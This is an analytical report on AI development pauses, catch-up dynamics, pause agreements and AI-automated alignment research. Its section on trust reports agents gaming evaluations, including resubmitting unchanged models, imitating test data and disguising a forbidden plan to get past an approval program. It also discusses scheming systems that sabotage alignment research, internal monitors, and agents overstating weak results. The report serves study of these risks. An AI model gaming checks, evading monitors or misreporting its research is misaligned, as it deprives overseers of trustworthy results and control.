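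We can check the 12-month estimate with the same arithmetic. A follower six months behind has to increase its effective compute 3.9-fold to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If its computing power grows fivefold a year and its algorithms improve 1.73-fold, that takes seven and a half months. Even without algorithmic progress, it takes only ten. If its computing power grows just 2.5-fold a year and its algorithms improve 1.73-fold, it takes about 11. A year is therefore a reasonable estimate for a follower that is short of chips, but probably too long for one with enough chips.

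A follower that overtakes a paused leader may still finish second. In Gan's calibration, a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower continues falls behind, but still completes the transition first, in month 39.6. The follower slows down after overtaking because it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same point. This helps little if the follower's first new system after overtaking is already dangerous.

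### Why a mutual pause becomes harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other as long as both comply. Gan asks how long complying remains in their interest. Their capability stays frozen but their compute keeps growing, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year of compliance and 5.7 months after two. This is also the time the leader has to detect the project and respond.

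Each government compares what it gets from different outcomes, in arbitrary units. A pause that both keep is worth 2.5 before the cost of inspections. Advancing in secret without a response from the other side is worth 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If inspectors discover the project in time, the other side restarts and the cheater gets only the 1.0. With an average of m discoveries a month and w months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

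m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383

Each government loses 27 × m from inspections and gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept inspections if m is above about 0.056 discoveries a month. To keep m that low, w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which the agreement can no longer hold.

An agreement can last longer if it also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about a third. He applies the same reduction to the 10% risk that the game assumes under cooperation. The pause is then worth 2.6, cheating is less tempting, and governments will pay for more inspections. They then need only 5.4 months to respond, which extends the agreement to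 month 25.5.

| Change to the example | Latest date at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| The response takes two months to carry out | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

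All of these dates depend on assumptions, including how much governments value survival and control of AI, the cost of inspections, and a risk of catastrophe of 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Gan also assumes the follower would take 12 months to respond to a secret American-style breakout by the leader. The 18-month transition and the follower's lag and initial catch-up time come from AI Futures Project's judgements.

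The game also assumes that passing the frozen leader is decisive, even though the follower would not finish the transition first. Gan then replaces the assumed risks with those from his own simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With these risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race in response to a breach. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is therefore firmer than any particular date.

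Even an agreement that holds delays AI by less than its full length. If the parties return to full speed in month 18.9, the formula for the transition gives a net delay of 9.2 months. With matched safety research and a return to full speed in month 25.5, it gives 13.6 months.

### The faster jump after a pause

Catch-up may also be dangerous in itself. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) made this argument during the debate over whether to halt training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Most proposals would have let chip research continue. If the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years. Developers could use all of that gain at once when the pause ended. The resulting jump in ability would leave little time to find and correct faults, and developers could no longer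 rely on slightly weaker, well-tested systems to help align the next ones.

Belrose thought ending the pause gradually would help but could not fully solve the problem, and she doubted that governments would manage to do it. She also objected to a pause for other reasons, including that enforcing it worldwide could lead to permanent tyranny.

Her figures matter most for long pauses, because at that rate chips provide only about a third more compute per dollar after 12 months. The fivefold growth in the worked example comes mainly from companies spending more, so the jump in compute after a short pause depends on whether they keep buying chips they can't yet use for training.

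AI Impacts replies that a jump requires developers to be able to catch up and the limit to end suddenly. A limit could end suddenly if a law expires, a court strikes it down or a foreign breakthrough alarms the government. But a policy that makes compute more expensive or slows the spread of ideas leaves no stockpile for developers to catch up with. Critics at the time also objected that supporters of a pause wanted it to lead to lasting regulation, not to a sudden end to all limits.

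Past technologies are a limited guide here. The post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for jumps after earlier pauses and gave the short answer "No". A later analysis of naval tonnage in the comments found signs of catch-up between the world wars for the American navy and perhaps the Italian, but not for the other great powers. One reader thought AI might differ from most technologies because the compute it depends on keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

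Stopping algorithmic research as well raises the net delay in the worked example from 2.4 to 4.9 months, but it might make the jump worse. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware and software as separate reserves of possible progress. In this model, if powerful AI is close, pausing software improvements can greatly increase the top speed of later progress, because developers would then have the hardware to run more AI researchers from the start.

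However, a faster transition isn't always more dangerous. In Gan's model, some of the risk comes from each month that a powerful system is in use and some from each advance in capability. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer waits with a fairly safe system and then spends less time with the dangerous ones. Under the same assumption, a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The model also treats fast advances as no more dangerous than slow ones. If they are more dangerous, as Belrose feared, catching up after the pause could cancel the benefit.

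AI Impacts suggests raising limits on training compute gradually, which would also increase the delay. In the worked example, suppose that after the pause the limit lets effective compute grow 225-fold a year, twice the normal pace on a logarithmic scale, until developers have used up their stockpile. A system due in month 12 would then arrive in month 18, compared with the middle of month 14 if the government lifted the limit all at once.

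## What AI assistance adds to alignment research

A delay yields more alignment research if AI systems do part of the work. The speed-up is the research time gained per unit of calendar time, so at a speed-up of three, a net delay of six months gives a team 18 months of research time.

AI helps alignment research partly because a developer can run many copies of a system at once, which is like hiring more researchers, and partly because each copy can write and reason faster than a person. But AI hardly shortens some steps in a project, and these soon take up most of the project's time.

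### How slow steps limit the speed-up

Suppose that a project takes a human team 12 months: five for coding and analysis, three for reasoning, two for waiting on experiments and two for checking the results. If AI systems do the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project still takes seven and a half months, so the speed-up is only 1.6. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same,

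speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p / s)

The table extends the example, with all times in months. The numbers are invented.

| What AI changes | Coding and analysis | Reasoning | Experiments | Checking | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Faster coding | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Faster coding, slower checking | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| Faster coding and reasoning | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.0 |
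| Faster coding, reasoning and checking | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Everything instant except experiments | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6.0 |

Checking could become slower because reviewers did not do the work themselves and may not trust the system that did. In the example, this slowdown alone would cancel most of the gain. Anthropic has had a mild form of this problem. Human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

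Testing more ideas also requires more experiments, and experiments need chips. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute. If it also rises with the square root of labour, a developer that uses AI to quadruple its labour but gets no extra chips only doubles its speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise says compute may limit research more as other bottlenecks disappear.

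### Serial and parallel research

Some work takes a long time however many researchers share it. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supposes that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of them into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that work in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four 25-year pieces, and adding people doesn't shorten any of them.

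If general AI is 26 years away, researchers have just enough time for the alignment work that must be done in sequence. Research that brings AI forward by two years leaves them too little time, even if it also completes all the work that could be done in parallel. Soares uses this example to criticise a common defence of research that advances both alignment and capabilities, which is that it advances alignment more. He thinks most such research does more harm than good.

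*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes two of Soares's examples of serial work, Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't "stack". Talented newcomers tend to start their own research directions, so a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time. A reader replied that many separate directions still help if a few are far better than the rest. In the reader's simulation, the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, though each attempt might need a minimum amount of time.

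Running more copies of an AI researcher wouldn't shorten Soares's 25-year pieces of work, but faster reasoning could. A system that reasoned as well as a person and ten times as fast would finish each piece in two and a half years, provided it didn't have to wait for experiments. Soares chose his numbers for illustration, and nobody knows whether alignment contains pieces this long. Still, the distinction between more copies and faster reasoning helps in interpreting the experiments, because today's AI systems do research best when they can try many things in parallel.

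### An experiment on ten alignment failures

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents ten known faults of language models to correct, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Training a small openly available model with each method took about half an hour on one chip.

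A separate program scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. It combined the results of three to five tests, so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on any one of them. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

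For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never optimised for. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced the faults but did not remove them. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not test and revise ideas, while the agents saw their scores and kept trying. The agents' winning method was also the best of about 150, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. For three of the faults, every human idea either damaged the model's other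 abilities or failed to score above zero. For the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

The amounts of labour were similar. Five agents working for 6.4 hours put in 32 hours, and the researchers had up to about 34 hours per fault. The agents had the advantages of feedback and price. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while a researcher earned $150 an hour. There was no clear difference between 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that didn't. Both groups of agents had read the same published research, though, so this doesn't show that they could do without human work.

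The result depended on short experiments. Five agents can train 150 models in 15 hours if each experiment takes half an hour. If a fault showed up only after three days of testing, the same search would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues expect this problem with faults that appear only when agents work for days, and they warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

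In another test, an AI system helped to align one slightly more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. That gap is small given that Sonnet 5 worked for two and a half days, while Leike reported that OpenAI's alignment procedure took three months. But the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

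In April 2026, Anthropic had reported an even larger advantage over people. Nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. According to The Next Web, they closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. This task, too, had a single score to improve.

### Two studies that the original authors rejected

Much research has no such score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any other submission. They gave one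 paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

Both agents did all the engineering without human help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled those of the original authors. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Each spent less than half of its budget for the model.

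The agents had to submit their drafts to AI reviewers, who pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. In dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning their studies. This failing matters especially for serial research, because a researcher has to notice that one step is wrong before building the next on it.

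Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same failings. This makes poor software around the first model a less likely explanation for the result. Still, two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the newest systems may do better.

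### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

The companies have much more experience with AI-run research than outsiders do, but their figures are self-reported and cover AI research in general, not just alignment. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large portions under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on internal records such as Slack messages.

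If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The actual speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

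Employees estimated their own gains to be higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, according to a summary by gentic.news. Both findings can be right, because a person who writes four times as much code may still have to wait for chips, reviewers and decisions. People are also unreliable judges of their own productivity.

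OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. During the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

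By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the company's total labour would be about four times its human labour, and by the square-root rule above it would do research about twice as fast. An agent's day is probably worth less, given how often people have to step in. OpenAI also reports that its researchers run more experiments each than at any time since it began tracking them in January 2025, but its supply of compute has grown too, so the increase is not all due to AI. The company doesn't expect overall progress to increase as fast as these figures.

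### Which alignment research people can check

Agents succeed at problems with a clear score and struggle with open questions. Carlsmith had argued in an essay on automating alignment research that agents would do better on work that is easier to check. When research aims to raise a number, anyone can see whether the number rose. Checking takes more judgement in ordinary science, where people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, predicts something new or rests on correct mathematics. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can't settle questions by experiment or proof and have to rely on thinking about them. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in these fields.

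He considers much of alignment research ordinary science. Researchers can test whether a training method makes a system more honest, or whether a tool for looking inside a system finds a fault they planted. Other work is conceptual, such as arguing about how a superintelligence would behave in circumstances that no experiment can reproduce. Chen and colleagues automated work that improves a measured score, and Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary science. Neither experiment shows whether AI can do good conceptual work, or whether people would recognise it.

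Carlsmith would automate the testable work first and use it to improve the ways people evaluate the rest. AI systems could help human reviewers find errors in an argument. Researchers could also study whether systems that work honestly where people can check them still do so where people can't. He is unsure how far this can go, and doubts, for example, that AI help would enable average online workers to judge new research in string theory.

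Carlsmith's intermediate goal is what Leike called an alignment MVP, or minimum viable product, a system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would qualify. He thinks it is probably much easier. People could supervise such a system without slowing it down by letting it continue while they review its work, and intervening only when they find a problem. By then, though, the system may already have built on the mistake.

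AI can already take over some of the checking. In the CORE-Bench test, a system must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. This saves reviewers work, but a reproducible result can still fail to answer the question, as the rejected papers show.

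In his debate with Alfour, Christiano also proposed using AI to help judge plans. One part of a model would devise plans, and another part, trained on the same data, would help people evaluate a random sample of them. Alfour asked how the evaluating part could judge complex, dangerous plans when nobody could safely include such plans in its training. Christiano asked in return what would enable the planning part, but not the evaluating part, to handle these new cases. He did think the planning part might have information about a plan's consequences that the evaluating part doesn't use in its answers, and his own research focused on that gap.

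### Trust in AI researchers

Besides making honest mistakes, an AI doing research might be scheming, which means that it pursues power for its own ends and hides this from the people in charge. Carlsmith points out that it could then sabotage alignment research or withhold good ideas, and might do so while working normally in other fields. Its success in those fields would be weak evidence that its alignment work can be trusted.

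He sees three possible ways around the problem. Scheming may not arise in the systems that developers want to use, developers may detect or prevent it, or they may get useful research even from a system that schemes. He finds the last option frightening because people would have to judge the research without trusting the system that produced it. In the worked example, this difficulty might lengthen checking from two months to five.

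Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it created training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that approved methods. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as their result.

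The low rate is only partly reassuring, because it counts only cheating that a monitor detected and Claude Opus 4.8 then confirmed. The same model ran the agents. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. A system optimizing harder for a high score could manipulate the evaluation itself.

### Whether alignment or capability research gains more

AI may speed up capability research more than alignment research, because more of the work in capability research aims to improve a measurable score. Carlsmith takes some comfort that other parts of capability research are also hard to evaluate. Companies will want to solve these evaluation problems for commercial reasons, in AI research and in other sciences, and alignment researchers can use the solutions. But he worries that the solutions may come only after AI has greatly accelerated capability research,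 when little time remains and systems are more likely to scheme.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) found that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not show whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety. They propose tracking automation with new measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. OpenAI says it cannot assume that alignment and safety will keep pace. Anthropic is also unsure how alignment would fare if AI systems designed their own successors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

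The balance depends partly on how developers use their AI labour. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, safety received about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the AI-driven part. This suggests that safety researchers at Anthropic rely on AI more than their colleagues do, though most of the AI-driven compute still went to other work. If alignment and capability research speed up equally, alignment researchers get more done each month but have fewer months before dangerous systems arrive.

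A pause doesn't automatically shift compute to alignment either. In August, OpenAI moved its work on Astra-class models to more secure environments. Within a week, the chips allocated to these models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI concludes that any discussion of pacing should also cover how developers use the compute that new controls free up. One answer would be AI Futures Project's proposed rule, which reserves a minimum share of compute for safety research.

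Christiano argued that developers can train AI systems for the work they want. If the systems spend 10% of their time on alignment, he said, then alignment is 10% of what their training optimises them to do. Alfour replied that it matters which tasks they learn first, and he didn't know how to ensure that they become useful for alignment before they become dangerous.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about which ability will come first. He expects any system that can escape human control to also be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts. Developers would therefore probably have systems suited to this research for at least some time before a loss of control. But that time could be short. Both abilities could appear in the same generation of models, which would then be useful for alignment only if developers could already trust it.

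Alfour feared that nobody would align larger systems of models and tools, partly because he thought AI learns so fast that the aims of such systems could change very quickly. Christiano replied that with AI "both sides of the ledger are faster, both the problem and the solution". To justify pessimism, he argued, Alfour would have to show that AI systems change in ways they are trying to avoid without getting similarly better at preventing those changes. Alfour agreed that he needed such an argument, but time ran out before he could give it.

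Christiano's reply is convincing against the claim that speed alone makes the problem worse, but it is weaker if the solution contains more serial steps. Suppose AI makes reasoning ten times faster but doesn't speed up experiments or human review. Work that relies mostly on reasoning, which might include some theoretical alignment research, would then gain much more than work that requires testing systems for weeks and persuading people that the tests are sound. Much of what a developer has to do before it can responsibly use a new system is work of the second kind.

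### AI help with demonstrating risks and verifying agreements

AI labour could also make developers and governments more willing to wait. In the simple model of the deployment date, persuading a developer to tolerate a lag of seven months instead of six postpones unaligned AI by a year if research removes five months of lag each year, and by two months if it removes none.

Showing developers the danger is one way to persuade them. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research would be worth having for this purpose even if it could never make superintelligence safe, because it could produce evidence that nobody knows how to do so. In 2022 Christiano found the existing demonstrations unconvincing, partly because no system of the time could plausibly have seized power.

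AI systems already do some alignment research. In the audits that Chen and colleagues used, one AI acts out difficult situations to test whether another misbehaves. For future research, Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test, and a model that would predict rare faults before training begins. Little evidence so far suggests that AI-made demonstrations change decisions, and OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 followed incidents with its own agents.

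AI could also help inspectors verify an agreement, because it can read far more records than people can. Anthropic's internal monitoring shows the possible scale. In August, about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor examined every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people.

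Anthropic reported these figures itself, and they don't show how much misbehaviour the monitors missed. The company was also monitoring its own agents on its own platform, whereas a government under inspection might hide a data centre or falsify its records, and AI can't read records it never receives. Both governments would also have to trust the AI used for inspection, which a company in one of their countries would probably have built. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development across several countries, partly to give alignment research time to keep up, but nobody has shown that AI can make one work between rivals.

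Governments might also ask AI systems when to slow down, what terms to offer a rival or how to respond to a suspected breach. Like conceptual alignment research, such advice would be hard to check, since a government can't run a negotiation twice to compare the results. The government would also have reason to question whether a system from a leading developer was neutral about pausing AI. The case for using AI this way rests almost entirely on argument, and there is no good estimate of how many months of delay the advice could add.

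## Whether delay can exceed calendar time

The claim that delay can exceed calendar time has three meanings. It can mean that a year of work postpones unaligned AI by more than a year, which requires either very productive research or a slowdown at the same time. It can mean that a year of delay contains more than a year of research time, which is true whenever AI speeds up the research. Or it can mean that people can keep postponing unaligned AI without limit, which is the most doubtful claim because, if technological growth keeps accelerating, a great deal of extra progress may take very little calendar time.

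### What a year of research gains

The simple model of the deployment date, with its invented numbers, helps here. A year of research removes b months of cost lag, and rising capability, which adds a months a year, needs b/a years to add them back. Therefore

years of delay per year of research = b / a

With a = 6 and b = 3, each year of research gains six months of delay. The model's larger delays also look less impressive when measured this way. At b = 5 and a tolerated lag of six months (M = 6), the developer holds out for six years instead of one, but those five years of delay take six years of research, so each year of research gains only ten months.

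A year of research delays the deployment of an unaligned system by more than a year only if b is greater than a. Suppose that a = 6, b = 9 and the lag is five months, one month below the limit. Without research, the developer deploys an unaligned system in two months. With a year of research, the lag falls to two months, and even if the research then ends, the lag takes another eight months to reach the limit. The year of research therefore moves deployment from month 2 to month 20, a delay of 18 months.

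Gains of this size can't continue indefinitely, because research can only remove a lag that exists. In the example, aligned systems catch up with unaligned ones after 20 months. From then on, research can keep the lag at zero, but if the research ends, the developer will reach the limit within a year. Researchers could build a larger reserve only by solving problems before systems have them, or by making aligned systems more useful than unaligned ones.

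### Research combined with a slowdown

If capability work continues at a fraction f of its normal speed during a one-year pause, the pause delays unaligned AI by 1 − f years. The delay can exceed the length of the pause only if the pause also removes existing capability, for example because a government destroys chips. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, losing half of it adds about three months to the delay.

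A developer that slows down can also keep doing alignment research, and the two gains add up:

years of delay per calendar year = b / a + (1 − f)

| Speed of capability work | No alignment research | b/a = 0.5 | b/a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (f = 1) | None | 6 months | 9.6 months |
| Half (f = 0.5) | 6 months | 12 months | 15.6 months |
| Stopped (f = 0) | 12 months | 18 months | 21.6 months |

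If b/a = 0.5 and capability work runs at half speed, the date moves back by a year every year and stays the same distance away. If capability work stops completely for a year, the date moves back by 18 months, even though research advances only half as fast as the problem normally grows. A full stop is the easiest way for delay to exceed calendar time, because it doesn't require b to be greater than a.

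However, the formula assumes alignment research continues at its usual rate during the slowdown. Cotton-Barratt suggests that some safety work may only become possible at a certain level of capability. Researchers could then run out of useful work during a long stop, and b would fall. Catch-up can also remove most of the gain from stopping. In the earlier example of a 12-month training ban, the net delay was only 2.4 months because companies kept buying chips. Adding six months from research gives 8.4 months, less than the 12 months the ban lasted.

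### More research time in the same delay

Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* explains why a delay may need to produce more research than humans could do in that much calendar time. Learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, developers may need the results very soon, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

The research time a pause provides depends on when it happens. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity. If AI speeds up alignment research by a factor of 1.2 before the sweet spot and a factor of four within it, a six-month pause provides about seven months of research time in the first case and two years in the second.

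If governments can manage only limited restraint, they have a reason to save it for the sweet spot, though Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is decisive. There may be no sweet spot, because systems that can radically improve safety may already be able to take over. Developers may also pass through it too quickly, or fail to get useful work out of their systems. Better defences could widen the sweet spot. For example, stronger computer security would make it harder for an AI to copy itself to other machines, so developers could safely use more capable systems. Carlsmith adds that AI may become useful for different kinds of safety work at different times, perhaps helping governments to coordinate before it can do much alignment research.

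### When AI speeds up both kinds of research

AI speeds up capability research as well. If it multiplies a and b by the same factor, b/a doesn't change, so a year of alignment work gains no more delay than before, and the developer reaches the limit sooner. With M = 6, a = 6 and b = 3, reaching the limit takes two years. If AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast, a rises to 18 and b to 9, and it takes eight months. Alignment researchers still get two years' worth of work done in that time.

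| Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of alignment research | b/a | Time until the limit | Alignment research time before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 8 months | 24 months |
| 3 | None | 0.17 | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 5 | 0.83 | 24 months | 120 months |
| 3 | 6 | 1.00 | Never reached | No limit |

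The ratio improves only if AI speeds up alignment research more than capability research. Alignment research starts at half the rate at which the problem grows, so it has to gain twice as much from AI to keep up. The experiments so far give little reason to expect this, because AI agents do best on research with a clear score, and capability research includes more work of that kind.

The order in which the speed-ups arrive also matters. Carlsmith worries that AI will be able to automate capability research long before it can do the work that safety requires. The third row of the table shows such a case. If help for alignment research took more than five months to arrive, the developer would already have deployed an unaligned system.

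These results treat the six-month limit as a fixed gap in capability, the gap that opens in six months at the old pace. A developer that fears losing customers would probably see the limit this way. A developer that measures its lag in months would take longer to reach the limit, because faster progress shortens a lag caused by extra compute. If both kinds of research sped up equally, that developer would again reach its limit after two years instead of eight months.

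### How accelerating growth limits the delay

In the model, a developer never reaches the limit if research always keeps up with the problem. Carlsmith comes closest to proposing this as a strategy. He describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up capability research and another in which safe AI improves people's ability to handle more capable systems. Developers would aim for the second loop to expand the range of safe capability fast enough to keep the most advanced systems within it, or hold those systems back when it can't. He presents this as a goal and doubts that developers can count on achieving it.

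Better tools for avoiding a catastrophe might not gain much calendar time. Christiano used invented dates to make this point in a 2021 comment. In his example, it is 2035, a catastrophe is due in 2040, and accelerating growth reaches a singularity in 2045, when technology changes faster than anyone can follow. Better tools can't postpone the catastrophe by many calendar years, because so much of the remaining progress happens shortly before 2045. People could use the more advanced technology of those last years, but slow human institutions would have little extra time to catch up.

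For example, each technical milestone in a series might be a similar step in progress but take half as long as the one before.

| Milestone | Time since the previous one | Date | Delay if failure moves here from the second milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 years | Year 4 | – |
| Second | 2 years | Year 6 | None |
| Third | 1 year | Year 7 | 1 year |
| Fourth | 6 months | Year 7.5 | 1.5 years |
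| Fifth | 3 months | Year 7.75 | 1.75 years |
| All later ones | Under 3 months in total | Before year 8 | Under 2 years |

Suppose systems would have become uncontrollable at the second milestone, but better alignment methods work until the fifth. This is a large technical success, since the three extra steps would have taken 12 years at the pace of the first, but it gains only 21 months. Methods that worked through a hundred more milestones would add less than three months to that. Better methods can therefore postpone the failure by any number of milestones and still gain little calendar time.

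Christiano described the same effect in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021). He expected little calendar time to pass before the world is changing drastically every month, but he thought AI systems would do so much thinking in the meantime that it would be a long time from their point of view. He concluded that the transition could go well only if some of those systems looked after human interests throughout.

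### Why slow institutions gain the least

AI-assisted research benefits most from such a delay because it speeds up along with AI development. A parliament that needs two years to pass a law can't finish it in 21 months, even if AI systems have done 12 years' worth of research by then. Training inspectors and negotiating a treaty face the same limit if people have to make the decisions themselves. AI can draft the documents faster, but legislators still have to read them and decide whether to trust them.

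Some people think only calendar time would help alignment. According to Carlsmith, as of early 2024 the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the enhanced people. Since enhancement would probably take a long time, this plan needs something like a sustained global pause. Doing more AI research during a short delay would help the plan little unless AI speeds up the enhancement, which Carlsmith considers possible.

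Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, gives a reason to doubt that enhancement would work without a long pause. He expects people to get little from the available methods before general AI arrives. After that, enhanced people could keep up with AI for only a few weeks or months, because AI would improve rapidly while human brains stayed much the same. Any benefit would have to come from better early decisions, such as how to align the first general AI. The argument applies to other slow measures too. A law or inspection system that exists before progress speeds up can still be useful afterwards, but there may be no time to create one then.

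### Whether alignment research can keep up

The deadline can keep receding only if b stays at or above a, or at or above f × a during a slowdown. There are some reasons to think that a might be smaller than the examples assume. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives a mathematical account of the cost. It assumes that a model represents concepts such as safety as directions in the space of its internal activity. The tax rate depends on how far the safety direction overlaps with the directions that carry the model's abilities:

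tax rate = (cosine of the angle between them)²

If the safety and capability directions are at right angles, a developer can make the model safer without any loss of capability. At 60 degrees the tax rate is a quarter, and if the safety direction lies entirely among the capability directions, the rate is one. Young splits the tax into a part that depends on the structure of the data and never disappears, and a part that shrinks towards zero as models get more dimensions. Larger models would then lose less capability for the same kind of safety. But the result covers only the trade-off inside a model whose safety direction is already known, not the research needed to find that direction or to establish that a superintelligent system has one.

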